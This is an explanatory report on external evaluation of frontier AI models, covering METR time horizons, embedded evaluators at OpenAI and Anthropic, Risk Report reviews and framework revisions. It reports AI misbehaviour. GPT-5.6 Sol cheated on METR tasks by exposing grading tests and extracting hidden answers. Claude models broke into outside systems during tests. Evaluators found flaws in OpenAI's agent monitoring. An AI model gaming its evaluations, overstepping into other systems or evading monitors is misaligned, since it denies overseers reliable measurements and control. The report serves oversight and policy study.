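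That result shows that OpenAI had fixed the known vulnerabilities. It is much weaker evidence that a skilled team could not find a new one in another six hours, which AISI could have tested. The first attack had taken so little time that a second attempt, on a working version, would probably have delayed the release by days rather than months. Under OpenAI's framework, nobody outside the company could require a second attempt.

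### Outsiders judge the safety argument

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) uses this case to argue that no frontier company should make the final decision on its own releases. The article accepts that the new safeguards may be strong and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans add protection. But it objects that the public has to rely on OpenAI's own claims about these protections, and that OpenAI has no obligation to follow an evaluator's advice.

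Anthropic agrees with much of this in principle. In its current policy, it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. If countries do this through regulation, Anthropic wants them to agree on standards of evidence so that developers can't seek out the most lenient country. It suggests that, until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

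Anthropic still makes the decision itself, but its policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers must comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and say where they disagree, but they can't reject the report. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

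The main reasons to give outsiders this power are to avoid conflicts of interest and gain legitimacy. The people judging the argument would not profit from the release, and one body could hold every company to the same standard. A company also couldn't lower its own threshold when a model got close to it.

A bigger problem is that few people outside the companies know how to judge whether a frontier model's safeguards will hold, and the companies can pay them far more than a regulator can. An outside judge may also be too cautious, since the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice a useful product it delayed. Delays would matter most for models that help defenders find and fix security flaws.

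Independence does not by itself give an evaluator the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. A nonprofit such as METR can be honest and expert, but no voter or parliament has asked it to make that decision. A government body has a better claim to make it, though it may want to favour a national company or use the model itself.

External evaluators can already choose which risk to assess. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose this risk itself and examined all four companies over the same month, which avoids the problem of each company defining the danger differently. However, no company had promised any particular response if METR's findings were bad.

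### Results that don't match the threshold

Companies write their thresholds to guide their own decisions, while evaluators build tests they can use on many companies' models, so someone has to translate the evaluator's result into the company's terms. The gap between result and threshold can be large, as it was for GPT-5.5. Five outside bodies tested that model, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and OpenAI's system card summarises their findings.

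| Evaluator | Main findings | What the evaluator compared |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Solved 90.5 percent of expert-level cyber tasks within five attempts, and completed a 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Success rates, and the hours an expert would need |
| Irregular | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, at less than half of GPT-5.4's cost per success | Success rates and cost |
| CAISI | No broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security | A version of GPT-5 that rarely refuses |
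| SecureBio | Beat every expert score on tests of biological knowledge | Human experts and other models |
| Apollo Research | An average score of 0.67 on sabotage tasks | Earlier models, the strongest of which scored 0.61 |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity but not Critical. None of the results in the table directly measures the attacks on hardened systems that a Critical rating requires. AISI's 32-step attack, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours, used common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, on a network without active defences. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but did not comment on hardened networks.

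The small number of attempts adds to the uncertainty, since one success in ten gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 45 percent for the true success rate. AISI also found that the model kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit of the test. GPT-5.5 did not complete a separate simulation of an industrial control system, the test most similar to the invented attack on a water utility.

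The outside results supported the High rating, but OpenAI relied on its own test to rule out Critical. It had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for days at a time. The model found promising leads but did not turn any of them into a complete working exploit.

Irregular, an external evaluator, did part of the work of relating its findings to OpenAI's capability levels. It concluded that GPT-5.5 could make it easier to run larger cyber operations, because the model can find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. This wording closely follows OpenAI's definition of High capability, which makes the finding easy to use but also means that Irregular had to decide what the definition meant.

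An evaluator's scale can be useful even if it isn't translated into a company's capability levels. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, to help governments prepare. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. A minister can use these findings to decide how soon hospitals need better defences, even though they don't establish whether a model is Critical under OpenAI's framework.

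### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

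For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks, from very short pieces of software work to open-ended research problems. It had estimates of how long each one takes a person, mostly from paying contractors to do them. METR recorded whether the model succeeded at each task and fitted a curve to the results, which falls as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

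Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.82, so the formula gives the model about a 29 percent chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. The model can therefore sometimes succeed on tasks longer than its horizon, and someone who can check the results and try again can get useful work from it on much longer tasks.

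Time horizon is measured in hours, so one model's horizon can be twice another's, a comparison that a ranked scale doesn't allow. But a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as dangerous, and no company has set a threshold such as "20 hours".

### From a number of hours to a judgement about risk

METR reached its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three steps, starting with a check of whether the model fitted the existing trend. The model was a modest improvement on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 95 percent interval for the new model's horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but other benchmarks and METR's own impressions of the model also suggested a modest improvement.

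METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become in the next six months. It calculated many plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models and assumed that the company might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It took a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable methods mostly gave less than 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its upper bound. The finding therefore also covers models that OpenAI had not yet built, which works like a safety buffer.

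Finally, METR compared that bound with two dangers it had defined itself. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was AI that can get the resources it needs to operate independently and resist being shut down. A tenfold speed-up leaves people only a tenth of their usual time for each task. METR thought that reading and correcting a model's code would often take longer than that, so the model would have to work almost without supervision. A model that fails half of all 20-hour tasks is not reliable enough to work that way. METR concluded that the risk was low unless the trend broke.

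The measurement is the strongest part of this argument. The comparison with real dangers depends on METR's experience that models do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR noted that models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes stocking a vending machine. It also cited its own study from early 2025, in which AI gave experienced programmers little or no benefit. Both observations came from older models, and a newer model could do as well in real situations as on benchmarks without any change in the trend of benchmark scores.

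METR also depended on OpenAI for facts it couldn't check. OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's results, and that it had shared any methods known to make the model much better. METR listed these assurances and assumed they were true.

Even a correct conclusion about the dangers METR assessed would not show where a model falls in a company's framework. METR asked about researchers becoming ten times as fast, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern fivefold and twofold increases in the pace of progress. There is no exact conversion between these measures, but a model could be well short of METR's tenfold figure and already past Anthropic's threshold.

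### GPT-5.6 Sol: a measurement spoiled by cheating

The first step failed seven months later. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

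METR has to decide how to score such attempts, and for Sol this decision changed everything.

| How METR treats cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the faster of two trends METR has reported, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

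It isn't clear whether attempts in which the model cheated should count as failures or successes. If the question is whether a model can do a researcher's job, they should count as failures, because faked results are useless to the company. However, a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. If the question is whether a model can attack a computer system, finding a way around the rules is part of the skill. Leaving the attempts out avoids this choice, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

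METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR had to rely more on OpenAI's evidence because its own measurement had failed.

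The conclusion was probably right, since Critical requires a very large change. But a finding that a model is "not far beyond the best existing models" is reassuring only while those models are far from the threshold. METR later judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly passed that company's lower threshold by 15 July, less than three weeks after the report on Sol.

METR's conclusion also covers less than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol had not reached even the High level for AI self-improvement, while METR addressed only the Critical level. Someone who read that an outside evaluator agreed with OpenAI could easily assume that METR had confirmed Sol was below both levels.

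Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI had caught other incidents through its monitoring and reported them to METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had a right to review the report before publication.

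### An invented hand-over

A good hand-over makes clear where the evaluator's work ends and the company's begins. Suppose the company in the water-utility case has trained a new model and asks an outside evaluator to repeat the trial with forty new volunteers. As before, a model meets the threshold if it enables a person with basic programming skills to take control of a typical utility's pumps.

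| | Who writes it | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Evaluator | Three of 20 volunteers with the model took control of the replica's pumps. None of the 20 with only a search engine did. |
| Elicitation effort | Evaluator | We worked for three weeks with a version that doesn't refuse and with standard hacking tools. We did not train the model further. Volunteers were still improving when we stopped. |
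| Uncertainty | Evaluator | The 95 percent interval for the success rate with the model is 3 to 38 percent. Nobody was watching the replica for intruders. |
| Position | Evaluator | On our own scale of five levels, the model is at level 3: it sometimes lets novices complete an attack on an unmonitored network. |
| Mapping | Company | Many small utilities have nobody watching their networks at night, so we count the replica as typical. We cannot rule out that the model has reached our threshold. |
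| Decision | Company | The chief executive is holding the release until our monitoring catches such requests and the evaluator has tested the protected version. |

Dividing the work this way lets critics say exactly which part they disagree with. A security engineer might object that most utilities do monitor their networks, which challenges the mapping but not the result. A statistician might want more volunteers, which concerns only the evaluator's part.

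To say that the model is below the threshold and safe to release, the evaluator would have to decide what "typical" means in a document it didn't write. It would also have to judge monitoring it hasn't tested and a release plan it may not have seen. The company could then quote the evaluator as having cleared the model, and if an attack followed, each could say it relied on the other. An evaluator that hopes to work with the company again also has a reason to give the answer the company wants. METR did place GPT-5.6 Sol below one of OpenAI's levels, but it gave its reasons and did not say that OpenAI should release the model.

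The opposite mistake is for the company to describe the evaluator's results in its own words. It might announce that 17 of 20 volunteers failed even with the model's help but leave out that they were still improving, which would be accurate but make a warning sound like good news. It might also change "the evaluator ran out of time" to "the evaluator found nothing more". Anthropic's survey error, in which an unanswered question was treated as a "no", was a small case of this. The simplest protection is for the evaluator to publish its four statements itself.

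Both sides can also easily skip the mapping. The evaluator publishes a number, the company publishes a rating, and nobody explains how one led to the other. The company can avoid this by writing down the mapping before it sees the results. For instance, it could say that it will treat the threshold as reached if even one volunteer takes over the pumps. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests long in advance because they went out of date, but a rule written a few weeks before a single trial has little time to become outdated.

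## Access, independence and publication terms for evaluators

An evaluator can publish its own findings only if its agreement with the company allows it. The agreement also sets which models and records the evaluator can see, how long it can work, whom it can talk to and what the company can cut from the report. If an evaluator reports no sign of sabotage, that is much stronger evidence when it searched the company's records freely for months than when it spent a week with files the company had selected.

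Suppose one in every 1,000 logs of a model's work shows it hiding a mistake. An evaluator who draws 3,000 logs at random has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

If the company picks the 3,000 logs, the calculation no longer applies, because the company may have left out the worst ones, even by accident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran into this problem when they investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

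A company may also check its records more carefully when someone else is about to read them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

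### Anthropic's procedure for reviewing Risk Reports

Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

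The trust can also request a public or private review of any Risk Report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A heavily redacted report on a model that could help create novel biological weapons would need a review only if the model had also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, so its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will probably need a review if it leaves out important evidence. This is somewhat uncertain because the announcement relied partly on future models.

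Reviewers must have significant experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies, though this rule would still allow a firm that gets most, but not all, of its income from them.

The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic wrote this rule before its shares began trading publicly, and the rule doesn't mention index funds, which now hold those shares. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers, which the trust must approve.

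Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so the review usually comes too late to inform their decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

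The reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic has to withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Anthropic can divide the report's sections among several reviewers according to their expertise, in which case there may be no single reviewer who has seen all the evidence. They have to address:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
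- which key claims they disagree with, and why
- what Anthropic could do to reduce the risks further
- how much Anthropic removed from the public version, and whether its stated reasons are good
- whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether the removed material matters to any of their disagreements

Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

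### The reviews completed so far

METR has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. It began in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage, for which Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The table covers METR's four reviews from 2026. None was mandatory, because Anthropic had not yet concluded that it had met the research threshold.

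| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Evidence generally clear |
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
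| 5 November | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

The March review appeared 29 days after the version of the report it covered. The other three reviews took longer than the 30 days Anthropic asks for under its mandatory procedure.

In May, METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the first. This is useful because a company that corrects its report after criticism could otherwise make the reviewer's objections look mistaken. METR also asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. However, according to the updated review, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private, an assessment the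 mandatory procedure would have required.

The October review had the weakest terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic could remove any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after its feedback.

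A veto makes a favourable review harder to interpret, even if the veto is never used. If Anthropic had blocked a critical review, the public might never have learned that it existed, so the published reviews could be more favourable than the full set. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it allowed METR to publish serious criticism in May.

The terms had improved by November. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended on the removed material. SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

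### From a three-week pilot to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to its internal systems, instead of waiting for a finished model or report. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

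The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI later told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. A full account of how to evade the monitoring could have helped attackers, which is a good reason for the delay and the lack of detail. The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because it protected no technical secret and kept readers from knowing how complete the summary was.

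In September, before that summary appeared, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But The Indian Express reports that, according to people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

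Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed from reports, not to approve their full text.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the third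 tier, which adds employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic must approve SecureBio's review of the weapons chapter before publication. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. For now, readers should treat reviews of different chapters of the same Risk Report differently.

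On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment work and safeguards. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares the four assessors' terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Access | Publication |
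|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't block findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
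| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, without confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents, and some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
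| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of monitoring but have not settled its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and would then learn how test results affect release decisions. None of the four is currently responsible for deciding whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. Their work relates to the framework mainly through the safeguards.

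Apollo's terms are unusually specific about what employees say. If an OpenAI engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented facts that only its employees know.

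### The access that Altman promised

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, and both promises followed the revelations about Hugging Face. Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation,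 so employees who want to report a problem privately have little reason to contact Apollo.

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

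Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat from the pledge. They had been closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

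OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the material looks bad.

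The critics are right about the pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues about agreed topics, for four months, would not have an ordinary job. The agreements are still valuable, partly because a narrow assignment can produce a more definite answer. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and Apollo has only four claims to examine:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
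2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people could learn a lot about these claims in four months. But they are much less likely to discover a danger that nobody had thought to include in the agreement, and finding such dangers is one of the main reasons to involve outsiders. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the best test of its explanation is whether the next agreements are broader.

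### Money and other kinds of dependence

An evaluator that earns its income from the companies it assesses has a reason to please them. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

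METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. Free use is less of a problem than a fee because METR can't spend it on salaries, but a company could make METR's research much harder by withdrawing it.

Some other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the industry. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator in September, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That may be fine for helping OpenAI debug its training, but the public should not mistake it for an independent check.

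An evaluator with no financial ties to a company still depends on it for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their work on Hugging Face, but said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Such choices are harder for readers to correct for than marked redactions.

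METR has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. METR has complete control over what it publishes from such tests, but it can't use them to learn about unreleased models, training or internal use.

### Weighing secrecy against independence

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Evaluators often work with several companies, so someone who learns how one company trains its best model could take that knowledge to a competitor. Each evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. If a careless evaluator leaked information, a rival or a hostile state could use it to build a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

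Some restrictions protect secrets with little loss of independence. Company laptops, escorts and a ban on taking documents home limit what leaves the building without changing what the evaluator can conclude. Similarly, a narrow list of details that can't be published, such as model architecture, protects secrets while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusions. A veto over the whole report, however, also lets the company block criticism that reveals no secrets.

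Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators. This could prevent leaks, but staff would probably speak less frankly with a colleague watching. Another proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder for outsiders to compare companies. METR compared four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, but needed each company's approval to disclose its non-public information.

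The hardest cases involve evidence that is commercially valuable and important for judging the risk, such as the methods behind Anthropic's faster research. If a company removes such evidence, the evaluator should be able to say that something is missing and whether its conclusion depends on it. Readers then know that they haven't seen the whole argument and can decide how far to trust the evaluator.

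In a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, METR also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. These conditions allow companies to protect trade secrets, and METR's arrangement at Anthropic already meets several of them.

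Anthropic compares that arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar daily access, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors. The White House Accord of September 2026 commits the companies to independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so the companies still negotiate the terms themselves.

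### Questions to ask about an external evaluation

A reader can judge most external evaluations by looking for answers to these questions. If an answer is missing from a report, it is safer to assume the terms favoured the company.

1. **Who chose the question?** An evaluator may have answered a narrow question well without having been free to ask about the most serious danger.
2. **Which model did the evaluator examine?** It may have been an unfinished version, or one with different safeguards from the released product.
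3. **Who selected the records and the employees?** A random sample or a free search is much better evidence than a selection by the company. The report should also list any requests the company refused.
4. **Could employees speak privately?** If a manager has to approve or attend each conversation, silence about a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.
5. **Was the evaluator still finding problems when its time ran out?** If so, more time would probably have revealed others.
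6. **What would the evaluator lose if the company were displeased?** This could be a fee, free use of models, future access or a possible sale of the business.
7. **Could the company block, cut or delay the report?** If it could, check whether the evaluator was free to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on missing evidence.
8. **Does the company describe the finding in the same way as the evaluator?** "No evidence of sabotage in one training run" can easily become "independent experts found the model safe" in a press release.
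9. **Did the findings arrive before the decision?** If not, they can improve later decisions but can't have supported this one.

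## Changing a framework and holding a company to it

A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, even when one of its models is about to reach a threshold. If an outside evaluator shows that a model is dangerous, the company can respond by changing its definition of dangerous. Companies do need to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the early versions before the models they describe existed. But readers may not be able to tell from the published text whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment that had become inconvenient.

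### Telling a correction from a retreat

Suppose the company in the water-utility case learns that three of 20 volunteers took control of the replica's pumps. Instead of holding the release, it rewrites the threshold to cover attacks on a well-defended utility rather than a typical one. It might have a good reason, such as a new survey showing that nearly all utilities now watch their networks at night, or it might simply want to sell the model.

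The date of the change is the easiest thing to check. If the company had changed the threshold a year before the trial, nobody could accuse it of reacting to the result. A change that comes just after a bad result, or just before an expensive requirement takes effect, needs a better justification. The survey would provide one, because outsiders could check its findings, which would be equally true if every volunteer had failed. A complaint that the old threshold was too rigid would be a much weaker justification, since a company can say that about any rule.

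It also matters whether a change makes the rules looser or stricter. If a company's mistakes were equally likely to be too strict or too lax, five corrections would all loosen the rules only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). But a company that started out cautious would have more overly strict rules to correct, so a run of loosened rules is a warning sign but not proof of bad faith.

A change is also easier to trust if someone who doesn't profit from the release had to approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object but has no veto. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

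The table sets the main changes against events at each company.

| Change | Timing | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Seven months before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections | Looser, though Anthropic added a threshold for AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Low and Medium levels and persuasion removed | Three months before OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High | Looser for persuasion, mixed for the levels |
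| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Eight days before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause commitment replaced | Two weeks after Anthropic said its lower AI research threshold was becoming hard to rule out | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: Tracked levels added | Two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity | Stricter |
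| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | Eleven days after OpenAI said Astra might be Critical | Not yet known |

### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that showed early signs of it. Since October 2024, the ability has instead been a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster work on safeguards. Anthropic said that it had used the old threshold as a stopgap while it studied the possible threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had first considered.

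The timing gives little reason for suspicion, and Anthropic added a new threshold for AI research in the same revision. The stated reason is harder to assess, because Anthropic published its new opinion in the changelog but not the evidence for it.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security is meant to protect against. It had originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone else whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that universal jailbreaks were a more likely route to mass misuse than theft, that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI system itself.

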